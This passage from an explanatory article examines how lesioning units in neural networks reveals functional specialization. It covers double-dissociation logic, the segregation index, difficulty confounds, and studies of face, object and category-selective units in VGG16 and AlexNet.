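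Sampling error can also make results narrowly meet the criteria for a double dissociation. With 500 test items, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about two points, so a two-point difference between lesions could easily arise by chance. Both comparisons need margins well above two points.

### The segregation index

Researchers often want a single number for how well two lesions separate two tasks. Dobs and colleagues, who ranked filters by the loss they cause, used a segregation index. It starts from the proportional drop in accuracy on each task:

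drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Each lesion has a target task, the one whose units the experimenter meant to remove. For each lesion, the index compares the drop on the target with the drop on the other task:

lesion score = (drop on target − drop on other) / (drop on target + drop on other)

The segregation index is the average of the two lesion scores. It is 1 if each lesion lowers performance only on its target task, and 0 if each lesion lowers performance on both tasks equally. For the faces and objects in the first section, it is about 0.85.

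The index does correct for one simple kind of difficulty. Suppose that every lesion hurts A exactly twice as much as B. Lesion 1, which targets A, causes a drop of 2*d* on A and *d* on B. Lesion 2, which targets B, causes a drop of 2*e* on A and *e* on B, where *e* can be larger or smaller than *d*. The two scores are

lesion 1: (2*d* − *d*) / (2*d* + *d*) = 1/3

lesion 2: (*e* − 2*e*) / (*e* + 2*e*) = −1/3

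The two scores average 0, as they should, because the sizes of the lesions cancel out. The same happens for any other fixed ratio. If A is always *r* times as fragile as B, the scores are (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1) and its negative.

But the ratio is rarely fixed. In the invented network, the mild lesion hurts A six times as much as B, while the severe lesion hurts B almost twice as much as A. Both tasks start at 90%, so the baseline cancels and points can stand in for proportional drops:

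mild lesion, target A: (30 − 5) / (30 + 5) = 0.71

severe lesion, target B: (70 − 40) / (70 + 40) = 0.27

The average is 0.49, which is fairly high for a network with no specialization. Once performance on A reaches chance, it cannot fall further, so more damage lowers only performance on B and raises the score of the lesion that targets B.

The double dissociation index of Saha and colleagues, however, is zero here, because the smaller intended loss (30 points) is less than the larger unintended loss (40 points). The index can be positive only when every intended loss exceeds every unintended one, so a positive index means that the two lesions pass the stricter test.

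The segregation index also does not measure how much damage the lesions do. A lesion that leaves the other task unchanged scores 1 whether it lowers its target by one point or by 45. If a lesion improves the other task, the score can exceed 1. For example, a 30% drop on the target and a 5% gain on the other task give 0.35 / 0.25 = 1.4. The index is useful only when reported with the four accuracies that go into it, and it is likely to be noisy for small lesions.

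### What the usual safeguards leave open

The most common control is a random lesion of the same size. If removing 1% of units chosen for task A does much more harm than removing a random 1%, the choice of units mattered. But a difference in difficulty could still explain why A suffers more than B. The chosen 1% might be general-purpose units that both tasks use heavily. Removing them could lower A to 60% and B to 85%, as in the invented network, while a random lesion might leave both tasks at 89%. The targeted lesion would then do much more harm than the random one, but the gap between A and B would still come from A's fragility.

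The number of random lesions also matters. If the targeted units were no different from the others, a targeted lesion would do more harm than each of three random ones a quarter of the time. A single random lesion can look selective in a small network, where one unit may carry much of the signal for a few items. Bullinaria found that small networks produced dissociations in arbitrary directions, including convincing double dissociations, which became single dissociations as the networks grew. Avoiding the problem took tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units needed for the task.

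A damage-matched lesion addresses difficulty more directly. Suppose the targeted lesion leaves A at 60% and B at 85%. The experimenter enlarges a random lesion until A also falls to 60%, then tests B. If B is again at 85%, random damage produces the same pattern, only with more units. If B has fallen to 65%, the targeted lesion spares B in a way that A's fragility cannot explain. Roll and colleagues made a similar comparison between attention and feed-forward lesions matched for total symptom burden or output length, which still caused different mixtures of symptoms.

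Matching lesions by their damage to A works only when performance on A is well between chance and ceiling. The severe lesion leaves A at chance, as would any larger lesion, so random lesions of many different sizes would match it. A matched random lesion may also need many times more units than the targeted one, and may disturb the network differently by removing a small share of every layer instead of a large share of one. As with choosing units, the matching and the comparison need separate test items.

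Two tasks can have equal baseline accuracy without being equally hard, because accuracy doesn't measure how close each answer is to failing. In Bullinaria's simulations, each output unit adds up its inputs, and its answer counts as correct if the total is beyond a threshold of 2.2 in the right direction. Suppose the total is 10 for one pattern and 3 for another, so the network gets both right. If a lesion removes half the connections at random, the totals fall to roughly 5 and 1.5, and the network now gets only the first pattern right. A network could score 100% on both tasks even if its totals were mostly around 10 on one task and around 3 on the other.

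Unequal chance levels are easier to correct. The experimenter can give both tasks the same number of possible answers, or express each loss as a share of the intact network's accuracy above chance. In the invented network, task A can lose 40 points before it reaches chance and task B can lose 80, so the corrected losses are:

| Lesion | Share of A's above-chance accuracy lost | Share of B's above-chance accuracy lost |
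|---|---|---|
| Mild | 75% | 6% |
| Severe | 100% | 88% |

The correction removes the reversal, since A now loses more than B after both lesions. The segregation index is still 0.39 on the corrected figures, because the mild lesion's score of 0.85 outweighs the severe lesion's score of −0.07. This is a good reason to report the two scores separately. The correction would not have removed the reversal if the shared resource had run out faster for B. For example, if the severe lesion had left A at 52% and B at 10%, the corrected losses would have been 95% and 100%. Even tasks with equal chance levels can decline along curves of different shapes.

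Testing several lesion sizes reveals those shapes. The experimenter can plot each lesion as a point, with accuracy on A along one axis and accuracy on B along the other. If both tasks depend on one resource, all the lesions lie on a single curve, with larger lesions further along it. In the invented network, this curve runs from 90/90 through 60/85 and 52/60 to 50/20. If the units chosen for A and the units chosen for B differ in function, the two series of lesions trace separate curves. Comparing these curves is more informative than comparing any single pair of lesions, but they must cover overlapping ranges of accuracy. If one series never lowers accuracy on A below 80% and the other begins at 60%, the curves can't be compared.

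In another control, the experimenter divides the object categories at random into two halves, chooses a lesion for each half in the usual way, and measures how well the lesions separate them. This gives a baseline for how much separation the method of choosing units produces when the two "tasks" have no meaningful difference, and lesions should separate faces from objects by more than that. But random halves tend to be equally difficult, so this control cannot reveal a difficulty confound. Splitting one category into easy and hard images would be a better check for that. If lesions separate easy cars from hard cars as well as they separate cars from faces, difficulty alone could explain the separation between cars and faces.

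### Crossed deficits without separate modules

Passing the stricter test rules out a single shared resource, but it doesn't show that the network has a module for each task. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) gives the clearest demonstration, using a reading network based on Hinton and Shallice's earlier one. Most patients with deep dyslexia read concrete words such as "table" better than abstract words such as "justice", but Warrington had described one patient, CAV, who read abstract words better. According to figures that Bullinaria cites, CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while the patient PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

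Plaut and Shallice taught their network 40 four-letter words, in pairs of one concrete and one abstract word that differ by a letter, such as TART and TACT. The letters activated a layer of intermediate units, which activated units for features of meaning. The researchers gave concrete words more of these features than abstract ones. A group of "clean-up" units received the pattern of meaning and fed back into it, which pulled a rough pattern towards the nearest learned meaning. A second network then turned the meaning into a pronunciation, and the intact system read all 40 words correctly.

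They removed random sets of connections from five places, at nine severities, and repeated each lesion 50 times, choosing a new random set each time. These are some of the average accuracies.

| Connections lesioned | Share removed | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Letters to intermediate units | 25% | 44.2% | 21.3% |
| Letters to intermediate units | 40% | 23.0% | 10.4% |
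| Meaning to clean-up units | 50% | 43.5% | 56.4% |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The 20% lesion to the letter connections and the 70% lesion to the clean-up connections pass the stricter test. The network does worse on concrete words after the clean-up lesion (28.4% against 52.7%) and worse on abstract words after the letter lesion (25.4% against 42.7%). A 40% letter lesion fails the test because the network does worse on both kinds of words than after the clean-up lesion. Of the nine severities of letter lesion, only the four from 15% to 30% pass against the 70% clean-up lesion. An experimenter who tried only one severity at each location could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

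The rows for 25% and 50% come close to a damage-matched comparison. Both lesions leave concrete words at about 44%, but abstract words are at 21% after one and 56% after the other. No single resource could produce that difference. But the segregation index for the pair that passes the test, 20% and 70%, is only 0.17, about a third of the value for the invented network with one shared resource. The index is higher when a lesion damages one kind of word much more than the other, and both lesions in this pair did a lot of damage to both kinds.

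Plaut and Shallice explain the pattern by how much each kind of word relies on each pathway. Concrete words have many features, so they engage the clean-up units strongly, and clean-up can repair a meaning that a damaged letter pathway has garbled. Abstract words have few features and get less help from clean-up, so they depend more on the letter pathway. Moderate clean-up lesions reduced help for both kinds of words and produced no significant difference between them. Only severe clean-up lesions left the network better at reading abstract words, many of which it could still read through the letter pathway alone.

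The researchers checked this account against the intact network and got a mixed result. They expected that, before clean-up had its effect, the patterns for abstract words would be closer to their final meanings than the patterns for concrete words, but they were further away. However, strong input pushed most clean-up units close to 0 or 1 for concrete words, while the units tended to stay near 0.5 for abstract words, which fits the claim that clean-up contributes less to abstract words. Every word used both pathways, in different proportions, so neither pathway was a module for one kind of word.

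Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined this double dissociation more closely and concluded that it can arise without modularity. Plaut also examined how results varied among lesions of the same size in the same place, which averages conceal. According to Malharin and colleagues, damage to the letter pathway mostly impaired abstract words and damage to the clean-up pathway mostly impaired concrete ones, but random damage to either pathway could impair either kind of word. Two simulated patients with opposite deficits might therefore have lesions in the same place, and Plaut warned against relying on single cases.

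Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network that had a layer for letters, a layer for meaning and connections within the meaning layer, but no intermediate or clean-up units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, copied each ten times and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 networks showed the reverse. Damage within the meaning layer produced only deficits for concrete words. This surprised the researchers, who interpreted it as a partial division of labour that had emerged in training.

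Plaut and Shallice's evidence for a double dissociation from one site is weaker than the averages in their table. It requires only that some networks do worse on concrete words and others on abstract ones, so even small gaps count. Juola and Plunkett (2000) found apparent double dissociations in a network with one route and one mechanism, and argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that such cases are the two tails of a bell curve. Neuropsychologists cannot easily rule this out, because they study the few patients with striking deficits. Network experimenters can make 100 lesions of each kind and report the whole distribution, which would show whether the two kinds differ on average or only in their extremes.

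Bullinaria holds that properly distributed networks without modules generally produce only single dissociations, but sees no conflict with Plaut's result. The two lesion sites contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of words, and the disagreement is over whether to call the sites modules. Some theorists reserve that word for innate, sealed-off systems, while others use it for any component with a somewhat independent job. Bullinaria suggests avoiding the word and describing what a network does when part of it is removed.

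Separate structure doesn't guarantee separate function either. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two groups of 25 units, gave each group its own handwritten digit to recognise, and varied the number of connections between the groups. To solve the whole task, each group needed only about one bit of information from the other. Yet networks with roughly a tenth of the possible connections between the groups showed only weak specialization, whether measured by ablation or from the groups' activity. Specialization rose sharply only when almost no connections between the groups remained.

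## Face and object recognition in a network trained on both

Béna and Goodman divided their networks into two groups of units before training. Dobs and colleagues asked whether an ordinary image network would develop such a division while learning to recognise both faces and objects. The question comes from neuroscience. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, had helped to identify the fusiform face area, a small region in the brain's temporal lobe that responds much more to faces than to other things. Nobody knows why the brain sets tissue aside for faces when it could use the same machinery for everything. The researchers hypothesised that separation is an efficient way to do both jobs. Experimenters can't vary people's experience of faces and objects, which begins at birth, but they can decide exactly what a network learns.

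### Features learned for one task serve the other poorly

Dobs and colleagues used VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below. They trained one copy to recognise individual people and another to sort photographs by object category. To measure how useful each network's features were for the other task, they then trained a separate, simple classifier on that network's activity, a procedure called decoding.

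*Why Are Face and Object Processing Segregated in the Human Brain?* (Dobs, Kell and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the work, included the same comparison. That test used ten images each of ten people and ten kinds of object that the networks had never seen, so guessing would get 10% right. The table gives the decoding accuracies from both versions.

| Images decoded | Face network | Object network |
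|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2022 | 82.2% | 29.3% |
| Objects, 2022 | 17.3% | 74.1% |
| Faces, 2019 | 100% | 65% |
| Objects, 2019 | 50% | 88% |

Each network did much better on the kind of image it had learned. The two sets of features are somewhat related, since in 2019 the object network still identified the right face 65% of the time. But a network that must do both tasks well cannot learn one set of features and use it for both.

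A network trained on both face and object recognition could learn either one set of features that serves both tasks or a separate set for each.

### One network for both tasks

The 2019 study first used accuracy to test whether face and object recognition need separate processing. The researchers borrowed a method from earlier work on hearing, in which a network trained to recognise both words and musical genres could share its early layers between the tasks without losing accuracy, but not its late ones. They built seven image networks that shared their first layers and then branched, each at a different depth, into one pathway for faces and one for objects. If the tasks needed separate processing from some layer onwards, networks that branched after that layer should be less accurate.

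Sharing layers between face and object recognition reduced accuracy only slightly. Networks that split into face and object branches after the last convolutional stage or later scored 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points lower on faces and 1.3 to 1.8 points lower on objects than separate networks trained on each task. The network that shared everything except its final answer layer recognised 1,000 people with 93.99% accuracy, against 94.60% for the network trained only on faces. On 600 kinds of object it scored 55.37%, against 57.22% for the network trained only on objects.

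This result could mean that the shared network uses common features for faces and objects, or that it developed separate branches inside the shared layers, which would make the branches that the researchers imposed redundant. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by lesioning the network, but not by measuring its accuracy while it is intact.

In the 2022 study, Dobs and colleagues trained one VGG16 to recognize both 1,714 people's faces and 423 object categories, and it performed nearly as well as the networks trained on each task alone. Gupta and Dobs (2025), who reuse this network in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, report that it has a single output layer for all 2,137 classes. To identify a person correctly, it must choose that person over every other person and every object. The labels did not mark which classes were faces, and Michalowski (2022),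 *An optimized solution for face recognition*, quotes Kanwisher as saying, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network."

### The lesions

Dobs and colleagues ranked the filters in each convolutional layer by how much removing them raised the loss on each task, then removed the top 20% for one task at a time. This was about 102 of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer. Removing the top face filters severely impaired face recognition but barely affected object recognition. Removing the top object filters had the opposite effect.

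Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, give accuracies for the same network and the same lesions. Accuracy on faces fell from 92.54% to 30.45% without the face filters, and accuracy on objects fell from 52.34% to 21.19% without the object filters. They report the loss on faces as 59.80 points, but the two accuracies differ by 62.09. One of the three numbers must be wrong, though the error is too small to matter for what follows.

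The separation between face and object recognition grew with depth. The segregation index is 0 when a lesion impairs both tasks equally and 1 when it impairs only the target task. It first exceeded 1/3 at the sixth convolutional layer and reached 0.75 at the thirteenth. At an index of 1/3, the lesion reduces the target task's accuracy by twice as large a proportion as the other task's, and at 0.75 by seven times as large a proportion. The first few layers therefore contribute similarly to both tasks, which makes sense if they detect edges and patches of colour that any photograph contains.

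Dobs and colleagues also counted how many filters appeared in the top group of both the face ranking and the object ranking, and the proportion fell from the early layers to the late ones. The lesions therefore removed increasingly different parts of the network in the late layers. The accuracies can't show this, because two lesions could share many filters and still have different effects due to the few they don't share. For comparison, two random sets of 102 filters from a layer of 512 would have about 20 in common.

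The network's arrangement loosely resembles the brain's. Michalowski notes that face recognition in both begins with general visual processing and ends with components dedicated to faces. But the filters in a VGG16 layer have no positions relative to one another, so the face filters do not form a region like the fusiform face area.

### Could difficulty explain the result?

The network recognized barely half of the objects but more than nine in ten of the faces, so object recognition was the harder task. The result therefore has to meet the stricter test, in which performance on each task must be worse after the lesion targeting that task than after the lesion targeting the other.

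Miao and Dobs report accuracy only on the task that each lesion targeted, but accuracy on the other task can be estimated from the index of 0.75. The face lesion removed 67% of the network's accuracy on faces, and the object lesion removed 60% of its accuracy on objects. If each lesion scored exactly 0.75, the proportional loss on the other task would be a seventh as large, which gives the two estimates in the table.

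| | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 92.5% | 52.3% |
| Face filters removed | 30.5% | about 47% |
| Object filters removed | about 85% | 21.2% |

These figures pass the test by a wide margin. The index is an average, though, so the two lesions may have scored differently. If the face lesion had harmed object recognition as much as the object lesion did, its score would be only 0.06, and the object lesion would need a score of 1.44 to bring the average up to 0.75. That would require the object lesion to raise accuracy on faces to more than 102%, which is impossible. The network must therefore have recognized objects more accurately after the face lesion than after the object lesion.

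The equivalent argument for faces is slightly weaker. The object lesion could have harmed face recognition as much as the face lesion did only if the face lesion had raised object accuracy from 52% to 60%. That is arithmetically possible, but it contradicts the finding that the face lesion hardly changed object recognition.

A single shared resource therefore can't account for the pattern. The other alternative explanations are also mostly ruled out. Both lesions removed the same number of filters from the same layer by the same method. Neither lesion brought accuracy on its target task near chance, which is below 0.1% with 2,137 possible answers, so no score was limited by a floor effect. If object recognition were just the more fragile task, the face lesion should have impaired it more than face recognition. Instead, the lesion mostly impaired face recognition, which was the easier task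 for the intact network.

The calculation assumes that the index of 0.75 describes the lesions whose accuracies Miao and Dobs report, and that the published figures are exact. Small errors in either assumption would not reverse the result.

### What the control networks rule out

Dobs and colleagues used the control from the previous section, which splits the classes at random, to measure how much separation the choice of filters creates by itself. The index was 0.01, so a lesion aimed at one random group harmed the other about as much.

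Random groups come from the same source, though, whereas the network learned faces from VGGFace2, a collection of portraits, and objects from ImageNet, a collection of photographs of things and animals. Such collections can differ in framing, lighting, background and image quality, and a network could separate them for those reasons even if recognising a face and recognising a chair required the same computation. To check, the researchers trained a network on one task with images from two datasets. The lesions separated the two datasets only slightly, which leaves the difference between the tasks as the main source of the separation between faces and objects.

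*Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) describes object recognition as sorting things into basic categories, such as tables and chairs, mainly by their three-dimensional shape. Face recognition instead requires telling apart members of a single category that all have roughly the same shape. The face filters might therefore specialise in fine distinctions of any kind, in which case they would work equally well for telling apart models of car.

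Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about the fusiform face area. Supporters of the expertise hypothesis hold that it is used to make fine distinctions among things a person knows well. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, cite evidence that the area also responds to houses, X-ray images and Greebles, which are artificial objects invented for such experiments. Brain imaging has found no region dedicated to cars, so the 2019 paper proposed testing cars against objects next. If separation in networks explained which categories have their own brain region, networks should separate faces from objects but should not separate cars from other objects.

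Dobs and colleagues extended the analysis to food, cars and other visual categories, and found varying degrees of segregation. They describe a widespread tendency for training to produce functional specialization without a built-in preference for any task. This makes the result on faces less special. It also complicates the link to the brain, because a tendency that varies by degree across many categories does not by itself explain why the brain has a region for faces and none for cars. The finding is easier to accept as a claim about networks, that training on two recognition tasks can separate the filters each task depends on.

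### Relearning after a lesion

Ablation shows which filters a trained network depends on, but the network might have learned the same task without them. Miao and Dobs investigated this by removing the dual-task network's face filters, object filters or both, and then resuming training. In one condition they lesioned the filters only at the start, so that the filters could recover. In the other they kept the filters switched off throughout. They retrained the network on either one task or both.

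Accuracy returned to its original level or higher on every task the network was retrained on, even when both sets of filters stayed off, leaving as few as 308 of the layer's 512 filters. Accuracy declined only on tasks left out of the retraining.

The researchers next tested whether the original filters had regained their roles in the networks that were free to recover them. After retraining, they removed the same filters again. Removing the object filters impaired object recognition about as much as it had before, so the network was relying on them again. The face filters regained their original importance more fully when the network was retrained on both tasks than when it was retrained on faces alone. Miao and Dobs suggest that object recognition is the harder problem, so restoring the original filters is the quickest way to recover it, while a network retrained only on faces has more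 ways to succeed.

Miao and Dobs also examined networks that had recovered with their face filters permanently off. Removing the object filters from these networks harmed object recognition about as much as in the original network. Miao and Dobs conclude that the networks had not repurposed their object filters for faces. This evidence is indirect, because a filter could start to support face recognition while still supporting object recognition. Testing face recognition after removing the same filters would be more direct.

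The face filters were still necessary to the network as first trained, since it lost two thirds of its accuracy on faces without them, but other filters can do the job after retraining. The lesion was also confined to the last convolutional layer. The sixth to twelfth layers, where Dobs and colleagues had measured substantial segregation, stayed intact and may have given the retrained layer most of what it needed. Miao and Dobs propose lesioning several layers to find the limits of recovery. They did not identify which filters took over, so the recovered networks may have developed a new specialised set or spread the work more evenly across filters.

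### Can a network trained only on objects process faces?

Zhao and colleagues argue for a seemingly opposite conclusion, that face processing, including the recognition of individuals, can emerge from general mechanisms for recognising objects. They took five convolutional networks, including VGG16, that had been trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and retrained only the last layer on faces. Any skill with faces therefore had to draw on features that the networks had learned from objects.

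All five networks told faces from objects with more than 97% accuracy. The researchers then ran two tests that psychologists associate with face perception. One used pareidolia images, photographs of objects that seem to have a face, such as food arranged to look like one. The networks classed 13% to 20% of these as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. In the other test, turning photographs upside down lowered the networks' face detection rate by 5 to 8 percentage points but did little or no harm to their performance on objects.

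The researchers repeated the experiment with networks trained on Caltech-256, a smaller dataset from which eight assistants had removed images of people and, in one version, animals. Most of the effects remained, although two of the five networks trained without animals no longer showed a significant pareidolia effect. The repetition matters because ordinary object datasets contain faces. Zhao and colleagues describe the faces in ImageNet as masked and blurred, but Gupta and Dobs note that many images in ImageNet's object classes contain faces.

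In the last experiment, the networks had to identify 1,000 people, again with only the final layer retrained. Those trained on ImageNet averaged 34% accuracy, and those trained on Caltech-256 averaged 20%. Both are far above the chance level of 0.1% but far below what training on faces achieves. VGG16 trained on ImageNet got 26%, the lowest of the five networks. In 2019, Dobs and Kell's team had trained a VGG16 on 1,000 people from the same collection of portraits, and it got more than 94%. The sets of people and numbers of images differed between the two experiments, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 70 points.

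Zhao and colleagues attribute their disagreement with earlier work to method. They object that earlier studies analysed how object-trained networks responded to faces without first training them on any face task. The objection doesn't apply to the decoding results above, because decoding also trains a new readout on a frozen network. The two procedures are nearly the same and gave similar results. Dobs and colleagues decoded faces from their object network with 29.3% accuracy, and Zhao's ImageNet-trained networks identified between 26% and 45% of the people. The papers differ mainly in what they compare these accuracies with, since 34% is far above 0.1% but far below 94%.

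The tests of inversion and pareidolia measure face detection, so they don't show whether the network can recognise individuals. The inversion effect that interests psychologists is a drop in people's ability to recognise *who* someone is, but Zhao and colleagues measured whether the network still classed the image as a face. For pareidolia, Gupta and Dobs compared five versions of VGG16 trained on different combinations of tasks. The versions that learned object categories represented pareidolia images as fairly similar to real faces, while the version that learned only to identify people hardly did. A network can therefore have either pareidolia or skill at recognising individuals without the other.

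In a further test, Gupta and Dobs covered parts of each pareidolia image in turn to find which parts led a network to classify it as a face. Only the network trained on both tasks relied particularly on the "eyes", as people do. Gupta and Dobs had also expected that network's responses to match human brain recordings better overall than those of the network trained on objects alone, but the match was no better.

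Training on objects can also produce units that respond selectively to faces. In *Deep Neural Networks Provide Insights into Distinct and Shared Selectivity*, van Dyck and Dobs (2025) found that such units made up as much as about 12% of a layer in an AlexNet trained on objects. In the middle and late layers, these units were more useful for decoding who was in a picture than units without a preference. But the researchers did not remove them, so their study doesn't show whether the network's own answers depended on them. Zhao and colleagues did not remove units either. They measured selectivity, and found that between 10% and 20% of the inputs to the final layer had activity that correlated with correct detection of faces, while fewer than 10% correlated with success on both faces and objects. About 5% of unrelated units would pass their threshold by chance. They suggest lesion studies as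 a way to learn how processing differs between their networks.

The two sets of experiments are largely compatible. Features learned from objects are good enough to detect faces and to identify people far more often than chance. Recognising people well takes training on faces, and when a network is trained on both faces and objects, different filters in its later layers come to matter for each task. Zhao and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that face recognition requires a dedicated architecture, but the network that Dobs and colleagues trained had no dedicated architecture either.

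The more recent *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* starts from a vision foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from a broad range of images. Such models do poorly on faces without further training, which fits the decoding results from the much smaller VGG16. The model was then trained on objects, whole people, and both sharp and low-quality images of faces, to handle all four in a single representation space. Good accuracy in a shared space would not by itself mean that the four tasks rely on the same units. The fully shared network of 2019 matched the accuracy of separate networks to within two points, yet lesioning later revealed two sets of filters in a network of that kind.

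Lesions of individual units may be less revealing in vision transformers. Miao and Dobs say other architectures still need to be tested, and VGG16 suits this method because each of its layers receives input only from the layer below and its filters are natural units to remove. In the image transformer that Saha and colleagues examined, sorting individual units barely separated content from style, but rotated subspaces separated them well. If such a network represents faces and objects in the same way, removing its top 20% of units for faces could damage both abilities even though they rely on separate subspaces.

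## Units selective for faces, scenes, bodies and written words

Dobs and colleagues trained their network on two separate tasks, using labelled faces and labelled objects. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained theirs on photographs without labels, so it had no separate face and object tasks. They then used a localizer from brain imaging to find its face, scene, body and word units, and lesioned each group in turn.

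### Finding the units in a network trained without labels

The network was an AlexNet trained on the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet with Barlow Twins, a method that uses no labels for what the photographs show. Barlow Twins makes two distorted copies of each photograph, and the network turns each copy into a long list of numbers. Training pushes each number to vary across photographs in the same way for both copies, and pushes different numbers in the list to be uncorrelated. The network therefore learns to ignore the distortions and to carry as many independent pieces of information about each photograph as it can.

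The localizer had 288 greyscale images each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled images. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other five kinds of image. The same rule defined the scene, body and word units. A unit here is one filter at one position in the image, whereas Dobs and colleagues removed whole filters.

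Prince and colleagues kept every unit that passed these tests rather than a fixed top percentage, so their four groups differ in size. The network developed very few body units. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of units belonged to one of the four groups. The chosen units kept their preferences on a second set of 400 colour images.

### What each lesion damaged

A network trained this way cannot assign images to named categories, so Prince and colleagues froze it and used labeled images to train one extra layer, a readout, to sort its activity into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The intact network averaged 61.5% top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses. They then set all the units of one group to zero in all seven layers below the readout and measured accuracy on every category again without retraining.

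Each lesion produces a list of 1,000 changes in accuracy, one per category. Prince and colleagues used half of the test images to find the ten categories whose accuracy fell most after the face lesion, and the other half to measure the change. Those ten categories lost 53.2 percentage points on average. After the scene lesion, the same ten gained 2.4 points. The other lesions produced similar contrasts.

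The profiles as a whole were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 (standard deviation 0.13) across all pairs of lesions. The face and scene profiles had a correlation of −0.21, so categories more impaired by one lesion tended slightly to be less impaired by the other.

ImageNet has no category for faces, bodies or words, however, and the categories that suffered are not the ones that the units' names suggest.

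| Units lesioned | Examples of the categories hurt most |
|---|---|
| Face | Dog breeds, seat belt, cradle |
| Body | Animals, articles of clothing |
| Scene | Places, large objects |
| Word | Insects, padlock, wallet, dust jacket |

The loss of 53.2 points is therefore not a loss of face recognition. Photographs of seat belts and cradles often contain people, so the network may have used the face as a clue to the object. Dogs also have faces, and brain imaging shows that human face areas respond moderately to animals. But the experiment does not test whether the network could tell one person from another, before or after the lesion. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that Dobs and colleagues found networks trained only on objects do this badly. They predict that training without labels on many people as well as many objects would be enough to learn it, but they do not test this.

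Lesioning the word-selective units had an even odder effect, because it hurt the recognition of insects. Prince and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may contain too little writing to reveal the lesion's effect on words. They also point to evidence that one word-selective area of the brain responds more to insects than to chairs or cars. Early experience with thin-lined things like insects might prepare the visual system for letters, but we can't tell from the lesion which explanation is right.

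The units' activity predicted the damage fairly well, although their names were a poor guide to it. Prince and colleagues measured how strongly each of the 1,000 categories drove a group of units in the intact network. The more strongly a category drove the units, the more accuracy it lost when they were ablated, with an average correlation of −0.57. Activity therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in damage between categories.

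Prince and colleagues attribute the link partly to the rectifier, which replaces negative activity with zero in each layer. A unit that a category does not excite therefore contributes nothing to later layers for that category. When they silenced the face units in only the first five layers, the sixth layer's response to faces fell much more than its response to other images, so face units in earlier layers drive those in later ones.

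The correlation did not depend much on how the researchers chose the units. For face units, it was −0.61 with the original localizer and also with a simpler rule that selected units responding at least twice as strongly to faces as to anything else. It was −0.54 when they removed only the most selective 1% of face units in each layer, and −0.60 when they lesioned only the sixth layer.

### Lesion size and category difficulty

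The four lesions removed different numbers of units, and the 1,000 categories differed widely in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 20.3 points in the intact network's accuracy across categories. Either difference could in principle produce results that look like selective damage.

The correlation of 0.02 between the loss profiles is strong evidence that the lesions did not simply hurt the most fragile categories. Fragile categories would suffer after every lesion, which would make the profiles similar. The ten categories lost 53.2 points after one lesion and nothing after another, so fragility cannot explain their losses.

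The lesions differed in size, which could affect the correlations between their damage profiles. Doubling a lesion's damage to every category would leave its correlations unchanged. But a very small lesion would do almost nothing, so its profile would be mostly noise and would correlate with no other profile. With only 50 test images per category, a single image changes accuracy by two percentage points. The link between activity and damage is evidence against this possibility, because a lesion whose effects were mostly noise would not show it, and it had nearly the same strength for all four lesions (average −0.57, standard deviation 0.08).

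Prince and colleagues also lesioned random units, as many in each layer as there were selective units. The damage then hardly varied between categories, and its correlation with activity fell almost to zero. However, this control does not match the selective lesions in how much damage it does. The scene lesion is a better control for the face lesion, because it seriously damaged performance on other categories but left the ten categories unharmed.

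Difficulty affects which categories appear in the list of the ten largest losses. A category that the intact network recognises 20% of the time cannot lose 53 points, however much it depends on the lesioned units, so the list favours easy categories. Expressing losses as a proportion of the original accuracy, as in the segregation index, would treat easy and hard categories more evenly. This limit on losses probably also weakens the correlation with activity, since a hard category can excite the face units strongly and still have little accuracy to lose.

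### One shared code or separate modules

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about what selective areas of the visual brain do. On the modular view, the face area is specialised for faces and has its own features. On the distributed view, the pattern of activity across the whole population of neurons represents every category, and low responses carry as much information as high ones.

Prince and colleagues propose a position between the modular and distributed views, which they call contrastive coding. Training requires the network to distinguish every photograph from every other, so the units of a layer must divide the whole range of images between them, and each unit's selectivity depends on what the other units cover. In their account, face units are one region of a single shared code, as in the distributed view, but the network can recognise any one category from a small part of that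 code, as in the modular view.

The readout provides the evidence for the modular half. Prince and colleagues trained it with a penalty on connections, and 85.4% of its weights ended up very close to zero, compared with 5.4% without the penalty. Accuracy fell by less than one point. The penalty might itself have produced the selective losses, because lesions can hurt a category only through the units that the readout connects to it, and the penalty can leave only a few. But the lesion results were the same with an ordinary, fully connected readout.

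The lesion evidence for distributed coding is less clear. The face units also contributed to recognizing dog breeds and seat belts, and lesioning them impaired the 1,000 categories to varying degrees, which fits a shared code better than a module reserved for faces. But a face module that also responded weakly to dogs would produce much the same pattern. Prince and colleagues call their result "implicit modularization", so part of the disagreement is again about what to call a module. Their firmer finding is that dissociable deficits can arise in a network without separate pathways, category labels or a task devoted to faces.

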